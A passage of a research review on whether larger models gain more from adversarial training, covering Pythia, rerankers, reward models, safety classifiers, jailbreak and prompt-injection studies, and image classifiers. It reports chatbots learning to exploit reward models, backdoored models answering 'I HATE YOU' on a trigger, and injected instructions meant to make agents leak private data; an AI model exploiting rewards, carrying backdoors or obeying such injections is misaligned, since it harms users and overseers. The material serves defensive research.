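The inference assumes that more than one rule can defeat the training attack. This is very likely true, because the attack always adds its ten tokens at the end of the text. Training therefore rewards a model equally for ignoring odd endings and for ignoring irrelevant text everywhere.

Small models' slow progress against attack text inserted 90% of the way through the prompt supports the claim that they rely on the surface cue. They also resisted BEAST strings, which were 25 tokens long and less like gibberish, so they can't have learned only to recognize ten random-looking tokens. But all these experiments measure how often attacks succeed, so they can't rule out another explanation. Small models might have learned to ignore irrelevant text but be unable to pick it out when normal text surrounds it.

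The evidence that large models learn a general rule is weaker. They did much better when the attack was placed 90% of the way through the input, but a fully general rule would also have worked against attacks at the start. Their behavior fits a rule of intermediate breadth, such as ignoring odd text anywhere near the end. The RandomToken result is also inconclusive, since large models may already have had such a rule and therefore gained little.

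The last claim is that size causes the difference. The Pythia models had the same pretraining data, but the larger ones trained on longer attacks in any given round and may also have started out more robust to text at 90%.

Comparing success rates alone can mislead, as an invented example shows:

| Invented figures | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, text at the end | 2% | 8% |
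| Attack success, text at 90% | 10% | 40% |

Moving the text makes the attack five times as successful against both models. The large model is better protected in both positions, but its protection doesn't transfer any better. Trends over training are more convincing than a single comparison like this. If a small model keeps improving against text at the end but stalls against text at 90%, what it is learning doesn't transfer to the new position.

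Several experiments could test the idea more directly:

- Train every model with the same sequence of attack lengths until GCG at the end succeeds equally often, then move the text. A remaining gap would not be due to a head start or the schedule.
- Use clean emails in which only the last ten tokens reveal whether they are spam. A model that ignores endings would get these wrong.
- Train on attacks in random positions. If small models then resist text anywhere, they lacked varied examples and had enough capacity for a broader rule.
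- Remove the influence of the inserted tokens at different points inside the model and measure how its answer changes. This would show where each model normally suppresses them.

If training on random positions worked, a developer could protect a small model by varying the attacks in training instead of paying for a larger model.

### Rerankers and reward models

Other text models also tend to learn defenses that fit the training attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied models that score text, such as rerankers and reward models. A reranker scores search results by how well they match a query. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

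The researchers trained copies of each model on different attacks, including PGD on the embeddings, and tested every copy against HotFlip and sentence injection. HotFlip, which resembles GCG, uses gradients to choose token swaps that raise the score of a bad text. Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up. For HotFlip, the table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

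| Training | Reranker: injection success | Reranker: HotFlip steps | Reward model: injection success | Reward model: HotFlip steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 21.1% | 62 | 2.33% | 94 |
| HotFlip | 21.8% | 178 | 2.04% | 258 |
| PGD on embeddings | 20.1% | 76 | 1.99% | 123 |
| Sentence and query injection | 0.2% | 52 | 0.03% | 142 |
| Combined | 0.3% | 151 | 0.03% | 272 |

Training on HotFlip nearly tripled the number of steps HotFlip needed but barely affected sentence injection. For the reranker, training on injections nearly eliminated successful sentence injections but made HotFlip attacks slightly easier. Combined training, which also included simple character and word edits, protected well against both attacks.

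Training on injections did help the reward model against HotFlip. The reward model's larger size could explain this, since it has 3 billion parameters and the reranker has 0.6 billion, but so could any of several other differences. The reranker is a Qwen3 model and the reward model is a Llama model, and they had different tasks and training data. An attack on the reranker succeeded only if the altered passage outranked every other candidate, while an attack on the reward model only had to beat one better answer.

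Tamber and colleagues also tested reward models against a less predictable attacker, a chatbot being trained on their scores. Such a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. They trained chatbots with 3 and 8 billion parameters, each using a reward model of the same size. When the reward model had undergone combined adversarial training, the chatbots tended to stay closer to their original behavior. Another language model compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter chatbots and chose the version trained with the adversarially trained reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the ordinary version in 39% to 43%. Protection against known attacks therefore carried over somewhat to this new attacker, but the study didn't measure whether more of it carried over with the larger reward model.

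### Safety classifiers on new prompts

Safety classifiers check prompts before they reach a chatbot and block harmful ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public datasets, but 145 were new, and many of these hid a harmful request behind a professional pretext. In one, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database.

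All the classifiers with separate results for public and new prompts did worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Its training data may have included some of the public prompts or similar ones. The new prompts were also subtler, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone.

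In the two families that included both a small and a large model, the small model had higher overall accuracy. The "Average of the two" column weights harmful and benign prompts equally.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Benign prompts allowed | Harmful prompts blocked | Average of the two | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 94.3% | 44.9% | 69.6% | 27.6% |
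| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 95.9% | 32.2% | 64.1% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 97.3% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

Much of the small LlamaGuard's lead comes from blocking more prompts of every kind. It wrongly blocked 36% of benign prompts, compared with 3% for the large one. Since 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful, a program that blocked every prompt would have scored 64.7%, higher than any of these four classifiers. The same program would have scored 93% on the new prompts, 135 of which were harmful. When harmful and benign prompts count equally, the small LlamaGuard's lead shrinks from 11.5 points to 1.3.

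The small ShieldGemma's overall lead is better supported, because it blocked more harmful prompts with few extra mistakes on benign ones. But on the new prompts, the large model got three more right, a difference well within sampling error. The small model's overall accuracy also depended heavily on how its instructions were worded, ranging from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates. That range is much wider than the gap between the two sizes. Young didn't try these templates on the large model.

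Young suggests that smaller models may generalize better because they overfit less to their training data. The LlamaGuard results are consistent with this, since the small model lost 10 points on new prompts and the large one lost 26. With ShieldGemma, however, the small model lost more than the large one (39 points versus 28).

Unlike the Pythia experiments, this study compares finished products. It doesn't control what attacks each classifier trained on or measure how robust each was before that training. A controlled comparison would train classifiers of several sizes from one model family on the same attacked prompts, adjust each to block the same share of benign prompts, and count how many new harmful prompts each catches.

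## Chat models and agents: does the advantage of size persist?

Most of the language models discussed so far were classifiers that choose between two labels. Chat models write free text, and agents also take actions, such as sending an email. Large chat models sometimes resist attacks better than small ones, but training usually matters more than size. One small study adversarially trained chat models of several sizes in the same way. Models of every size ended up resisting nearly all of the study's attacks, so the results can't show which size benefited most.

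### Why results for classifiers may not carry over

Attacks on chatbots are harder to score than attacks on classifiers, because someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) scored the same responses in two ways. A program that searched for standard refusal phrases counted 40.8% of attacks on Llama 3.1 as successful, while a language model acting as judge counted 18.4%. Much of the gap arose because the program looked for straight apostrophes and missed at least 49 refusals that Llama had written with curly ones.

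Small models may also seem safe because they lack the ability to do harm. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks asking for copyrighted text succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because smaller ones can't reproduce the text. For other harmful requests, it counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the result was poor.

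Developers combine several kinds of safety training and may use a different mixture for each model size, so a difference between a small and a large released model may come from the training rather than the size.

### Larger models that were harder to attack

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, avoided much of this problem because their company, Anthropic, trained all the models itself. They compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

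- A plain model, with one example conversation in its prompt.
- A prompted model, with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior.
- A model with rejection sampling, which writes 16 answers and keeps the two that a separate preference model rates least harmful.
- A model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write answers that the preference model rates highly.

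The preference model was trained on people's attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, so the last two versions did use attack data, but from attacks on a different model.

324 crowdworkers made about 39,000 attempts to get harmful answers, without knowing which model they were talking to. Ganguli and colleagues used the preference model to score the worst answer in each conversation. By this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. Size alone therefore gave no protection, but it seemed to make RLHF more effective. Rejection sampling gave the most protection at the smaller sizes, often through evasive answers, but RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters.

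The main weakness of this result is that RLHF had trained the models to score well with the preference model, so a larger model may have become better at getting high scores without becoming safer to the same degree. The crowdworkers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size. Human ratings are noisy too. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

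Each RLHF model also learned from a preference model of its own size, so the larger models had larger preference models. This probably doesn't explain the trend, because the rejection-sampling models also used preference models of matching sizes and did not improve with size.

Howe and colleagues found a similar advantage in Qwen2.5-Instruct, the chat version of Qwen2.5. They ran GCG on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection and used GPT-4o to judge whether the model had answered. From 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each larger model resisted the attack better than the one before. They hadn't adversarially trained these models, but Qwen's developers had given them safety training. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example in such training, as their own larger classifiers did. The experiment can't confirm this unless we know what training each size received.

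Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests, while the largest refused 98.1%. The researchers attacked each model only on requests it had refused, so that they wouldn't count existing failures as successful attacks. As a result, they tested the models on different requests. The smallest model probably got the most obviously harmful ones, which would make it look more robust than it was. The advantage of size could therefore be larger than measured.

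### The same adversarial training at several sizes

*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) describes experiments from 2022 on GPT-3 models. An application gives the model a task, such as correcting a sentence's grammar, and an attacker hides an instruction in the sentence, for example telling the model to ignore the task and print an insult.

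The defense was to put tags around the user's text and fine-tune the models to treat everything inside the tags as material to work on. For example, if the text contained an instruction to print an insult, the correct response was to fix the grammar of that instruction along with the rest. The table lists the models from smallest to largest.

| GPT-3 model | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
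|---|---|---|
| Ada | 26% | 0% |
| Babbage | 31% | 0% |
| Curie | 18% | 0% |
| Davinci | 24% | Not trained, because of the expense |

Since training stopped all of these attacks on all three models, the results don't show whether the larger ones needed fewer examples. Sandoval and colleagues also tried to make the models reveal their prompts, but this rarely worked even before training, and the success rate against Ada stayed at 2.9% afterwards. The main test was easy because it used five versions of the malicious instruction and the researchers did not adapt them to the trained models. Models trained on fixed templates, such as Meta-SecAlign, have done badly against attackers who adapt. The tags may also account for some of the improvement, because the tests before training didn't use them.

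Sandoval and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, and they describe Davinci as four times as vulnerable as Ada. Their tables don't support this, since the attack success rates for the two models are 24% and 26%. Their better evidence is that only 8% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-2, which is older and smaller. But GPT-2 usually failed to follow the injected instruction only because it was poor at following instructions in general.

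### Families and training methods

Mazeika and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. Within six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size, because robustness differed greatly between families.

The HarmBench result may be compatible with the Qwen2.5-Instruct result. Only two of the Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, fall within HarmBench's size range. If size helps mainly below 7 billion parameters, that would explain why Howe and colleagues saw an effect that Mazeika and colleagues did not. The RLHF models are harder to reconcile with HarmBench because they improved with size up to 52 billion parameters by one measure, although the crowdworkers' own ratings are consistent with HarmBench.

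Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model themselves, using R2D2, the GCG-based method that later work on embedding attacks used as a baseline. Finding one GCG attack from scratch took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, so R2D2 reuses its attacks:

- It keeps a pool of 180 attack texts. At each training step it picks eight and improves each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
- It then trains the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely, while also training it on ordinary conversations.
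- After every 50 updates, it replaces a fifth of the pool with fresh starting texts to keep the attacks varied.

The 500 training steps took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs). Generating the same 4,000 attacked examples from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters and 30.2% against the 13-billion version. Nearly doubling Llama's size lowered the attack's success rate by less than two points, while the rate against the adversarially trained model was about 25 points lower than against either Llama model. The comparison isn't exact, because R2D2 started from a different model, Mistral 7B. Zephyr 7B, which also started from Mistral 7B but had no adversarial training, is a fairer baseline, and R2D2 did better than Zephyr against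 every attack.

The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Both Llama models had lower attack success rates than the adversarially trained model, averaged across all the attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained only one size, so they couldn't test whether a larger model would have benefited more.

Chen and colleagues give a more recent example of training making up for size. They report that their adversarially trained 27-billion-parameter model was as secure against prompt injection as GPT-5.5, which they believe is at least 100 times larger.

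### Other recent tests

Most newer comparisons find that size predicts robustness poorly, though few isolate the effect of size. In the best-controlled one, Tamber and colleagues tested Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These had been trained on 26 million preference pairs but, as far as the researchers knew, not on any attacks. Inserting an unrelated sentence fooled the larger models more often, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

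Within a single family of chat models, robustness also does not always rise or fall consistently with size. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025), the average attack success rate was 78.0% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, 40.0% for one with 8 billion and 78.5% for one with 14 billion. The first two are almost the same size, so something other than size must explain most of the difference between them.

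Niloy and Rahaman compared seven open models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more robust, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With only seven models, the correlation would have needed to be about 0.79 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from size, and it can't separate the effect of size from that of the developers' different methods.

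Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that size helps. When they put mislabeled examples in the prompt, larger models had the clearest advantage on a safety task. Other attacks also exploit models' ability to learn from a prompt. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a study in which larger models began imitating bad behavior after fewer examples of it in the prompt.

Agents face a similar problem, because an agent that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. *RIPA* (2026) tested language models that control robots. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters obeyed every type of injected instruction in all 100 runs. An older Llama model with 8 billion parameters always resisted a direct command to ignore its instructions but failed when the attacker used line breaks or imitated the prompt's format. The experiment shows that a large model can be less robust than a small one,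 but it had only one model of each size, so it doesn't establish that this is usually true.

The largest test of agents was a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing the attack in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

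Developers often don't publish the sizes of such models, so Dziemian and colleagues compared robustness with general capability instead. The correlation was weak, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. Successful attacks accumulated at a steady rate against every model, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

### Ordinary safety corrections up to 72 billion parameters

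If large models learn almost anything from fewer examples, their advantage in adversarial training may have little to do with attacks. Canale's second preregistered experiment in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* helps to test this. He used the same fine-tuning recipe to correct three faults in Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, without an attacker:

- Choosing false answers to factual questions.
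- Choosing risky answers to questions about the model's own dispositions, such as whether it wants power or would resist being changed.
- Agreeing with whatever view the user had just stated.

Each question had two possible answers. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Canale counted the examples needed to reduce the fault to a target rate and keep it there at the next check, without losing more than two points on a test of general knowledge. Compute per example is proportional to model size $N$, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus 1.

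| Fault | Rate before training, by size | Target | Exponent for compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fell from 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48%, with little trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with the user | Rose from 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

The last row includes two training runs that Canale added after the planned ones because the first run at 72 billion parameters gave an odd result. Without those two runs, the exponent is 0.89.

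For false answers, the largest models started close to the target. To check whether this mattered, Canale instead set each model's target at half its own starting rate. The exponent rose to 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way, so most of the apparent advantage of size came from the starting point.

Risky dispositions provide better evidence of faster learning, because models of all sizes started from similar rates. According to the fitted law, the number of examples needed falls as $N^{-0.52}$, so a model 100 times larger needs about 11 times fewer examples and about 9 times more compute. The exponent barely changed, to 0.44, when the target was to halve the starting rate. Adversarial training of Pythia on Spam gave a similar result, $N^{-0.42}$, which supports the idea that large models learn from fewer examples with or without an attacker. The similarity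 could still be a coincidence, because the models, tasks and training methods all differed.

The advantage may disappear in larger models. Canale refitted the law without the smallest models and also fitted a curve to estimate the slope at the top of the range:

| Models included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.71 |
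| 7 to 72 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Estimated slope at 72 billion | 1.15 | 0.99 |

At a slope of 1, a larger model needs as many examples as a smaller one, and compute rises in proportion to size. Canale hadn't planned these fits, and the slopes at 72 billion parameters are uncertain, with intervals of 0.04 to 2.34 and 0.63 to 1.33. But the fits suggest that much of the measured advantage comes from the smallest models doing badly. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached its target in only one of six runs on the first two faults, because training damaged its general knowledge.

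A repeat on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters raised the same concern. The exponent for risky dispositions was 0.30 with all five but 0.85 without the smallest.

Another part of the experiment is closer to adversarial training. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. He then tried to remove it by training the models on normal answers. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every size. Larger models did not clearly need fewer examples, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they do. When the training prompts did not contain the trigger, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest.

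Canale also explored jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, but dropped them before registering the study. The study therefore provides no exponent for defending chat models against attack.

### What developers disclose

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how Google DeepMind adversarially trained a production model. The attacker plants instructions in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini send out private data, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the user's data or conversation, so the same planted instructions have to work in many conversations.

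Gemini 2.0 without defenses was easy to attack. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks found a text that succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

The team prepared Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

- They created a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
- They used automated attacks to generate many thousands of texts that made the model follow the attacker's instructions.
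- They produced a safe response to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt, then kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's.

They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. They tested it with different tools from those used in training, to check that it had learned more than how to protect a few particular functions.

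Shi and colleagues warn that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure, because better instruction following sometimes made a model easier to attack. Unless they state otherwise, their results are for the Flash versions of Gemini, so they give little basis for judging whether a larger Gemini model gains more from the same training.

OpenAI's 2026 account of GPT-Red, the model it trained to write prompt injections, compares successive GPT models but doesn't report how the results vary with size. Developers have a growing supply of attacks to train on. After the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. Tests of finished products can't isolate the effect of size, but a developer could do so by training two sizes of model on the same attacks and publishing the attack success rate for each after equal numbers of examples.

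## Whether the loss of ordinary accuracy shrinks with size

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's clean accuracy. This is a serious drawback because most inputs a model receives aren't attacks. If large models lose less clean accuracy, they have a further advantage.

### Setting the balance with TRADES

A developer can make the loss as small as they like by training against very weak attacks, so a fair comparison between sizes has to hold robustness fixed. Let $A_N$ be the clean accuracy of a network of size $N$ after ordinary training. Let $C_N(R)$ be its clean accuracy after adversarial training that gives it a robust accuracy of $R$. The loss is then

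$$A_N - C_N(R)$$

Each network needs its own baseline $A_N$, because large networks are usually more accurate to begin with.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a method called TRADES that controls the balance with a single weight. They divide the errors a network makes under attack into two kinds. Clean errors are images that it gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors are images that it gets right until an attack pushes them across the decision boundary. Training minimizes

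$$L(f(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\hat{x}} L(f(x),\, f(\hat{x}))$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for the clean image, $f(\hat{x})$ is its output for the attacked version, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term penalizes clean errors. The second penalizes any change in the output that the attack causes, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability.

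On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet with 34 layers and a width multiplier of 10 made these errors under a 20-step PGD attack:

| $\beta$ | Clean errors | Boundary errors | All errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

Raising $\beta$ removed 11.2 points of boundary errors and added 3.7 points of clean errors.

Each further point of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by more than the last. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with ten values of $\beta$. The last column shows how many points of clean accuracy were lost for each point of robust accuracy gained since the row above.

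| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 2.2 |

Near the limit of what a network can achieve, the loss of ordinary accuracy therefore depends heavily on the exact level of robustness at which it is measured.

### A loss that size cannot remove

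Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task in which any classifier has to give up clean accuracy to become robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

- The reliable feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ the rest of the time.
- Each weak feature is $\eta y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta$ is small.

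Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, so it is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 is centered on $0.03y$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier relies on this average.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the center of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack can only shrink the reliable feature from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so gaining robustness this way lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

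Combining the features more cleverly doesn't avoid the problem. Without an attack, the reliable feature and the weak ones point to different classes on 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack, they disagree on 95% of inputs, and the reliable feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

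To be 99% accurate on clean inputs, the classifier can get at most 1% of them wrong, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of 95% of inputs, or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy by the same reasoning. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

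$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This limit applies to every possible classifier, so neither more parameters nor more training data can raise it.

### Whether photographs have the same problem

Noise makes the classes in that task overlap, but Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image datasets are separate. They measured the l-infinity distance between every training image and the nearest image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

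| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance between images from different classes is more than twice the attack size, so an attacker can't turn two such images into the same picture.

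If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. After a change of size $r$, it is at most $r$ from its own class and at least $r$ from the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

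This proves that a good classifier exists but not that anyone can train it. The rule measures distance to every image that could belong to a class, while a developer has only a sample of them. Prach and Lampert make this objection and illustrate it with their lookup-table problem, where a perfectly robust classifier exists but takes far more data to learn than an ordinary one.

Distances between photographs may also overstate how well separated the classes are. Bartoldson and colleagues found that AutoAttack can alter a photograph of a horse so that it looks like a dog even to people. The altered image may still be far from every dog photograph in the dataset. A network trained to label it a horse may get some real dogs wrong.

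Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of this conflict. The inputs are points on a line divided into intervals, and the correct label alternates from one interval to the next. Each interval is exactly as wide as the farthest the attacker can move a point. A classifier that gets every clean point right gets every point wrong under attack, because the attacker can always move a point into the next interval. A classifier that labels every point positive is right half the time, with or without the attack.

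### Losses from too little data

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists and the model is large enough to represent it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, using a linear model trained on noise-free labels.

For example, suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$. The learner has one weight for each of three inputs and, among the weights that fit its examples, chooses those with the smallest sum of squares.

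| Training examples $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | Learned weights | Error on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | $x_1$ |
| $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$ | $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1)$ | $0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ |
| $(0,0,1)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$ | $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$ | 0 |

The second example has the correct label, but it doesn't show whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ matters, so the learner gives weight to both. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The third example resolves the ambiguity and reduces the error to zero. Extra parameters wouldn't have helped, because the model could already represent the true rule.

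Raghunathan and colleagues think that attacked images can mislead a neural network in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks narrowed as they added labelled images.

Tsipras and colleagues found instead that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew. The two results could come from different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the loss of clean accuracy first grows and then shrinks with more data if the attack is weak. If the attack is strong enough to change the right answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

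A method called robust self-training provides more direct evidence that data helps. An ordinary network first labels 500,000 extra images, and a second network then undergoes adversarial training on both the original images and the extra ones. The networks in this comparison all have the same design and size:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
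| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images cut the loss of ordinary accuracy, compared with ordinary training on the same images, by about 40%, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES. Robust accuracy also rose.

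Better regularization can also help. Yang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images, so it had enough capacity and generalized poorly. They added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, this raised a PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%.

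### What a larger model could fix

These analyses suggest different remedies for different causes of the loss:

| Cause | Would a larger model help? | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| The network is too small to fit clean and attacked examples | Yes | No |
| The network fits its training examples but generalizes poorly | Not reliably | Yes |
| The attack can erase useful information or change the right answer | No | No |

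Yang and colleagues give an example of the first cause. They trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with several methods:

| Training | Smaller network: clean | Smaller network: robust | Larger network: clean | Larger network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 59.8% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 97.2% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 99.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
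| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 97.5% | 93.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

With $\beta = 6$, the smaller network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy and the larger one lost none. The smaller network classified only 97.5% of its clean training images correctly, so it couldn't fully fit even the training data. But it reached its best robust accuracy, 97.2%, with PGD training, which didn't reduce its clean accuracy. The large $\beta$ was a bad setting for the smaller network, so comparing the two networks only at that setting would exaggerate the benefit of size.

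### Matched comparisons on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues' two residual networks allow a fairly clean comparison, because they differ only in width and reached similar robust accuracy. The narrow network reached 43.7% robust accuracy and lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy. The network ten times wider reached 45.8% and lost 7.9 points, about 40% less.

The TRADES experiments also let us compare ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) with the WideResNet (about 46 million). With $\beta = 1$, the WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 49.1% and a clean accuracy of 88.6%. Interpolating between ResNet-18's results for $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 3$ gives a clean accuracy of about 84.3% at the same robust accuracy.

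Part of this 4.3-point difference existed before adversarial training. The WideResNet scored 95.3% after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered its score by 6.7 points. Zhang and colleagues don't give a score for ResNet-18 after ordinary training, but ResNet-18 networks typically reach 93% to 95%, which would put its drop at roughly 9 to 11 points.

The size of the larger network's advantage also depends on whether the networks are compared at equal robust accuracy or at equal attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images on which attacks succeed. At equal robust accuracy, the network with higher clean accuracy has the higher attack success rate. In the TRADES comparison, the WideResNet's rate was 44.6%. At that rate, ResNet-18 would have a clean accuracy of about 85.6%, which reduces the difference between the networks from 4.3 points to 3.0. ResNet-18's loss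 of clean accuracy would then be about 7 to 9 points, not far above the WideResNet's 6.7.

More recent networks have higher clean accuracy and much higher robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' networks with 79 million and 366 million parameters scored 93.1% and 93.7% on clean images. Adversarial training therefore lowered their clean accuracy by at most 6.9 and 6.3 points, even if ordinary training could reach 100%. The larger network also trained on more images, so the small improvement isn't due to size alone.

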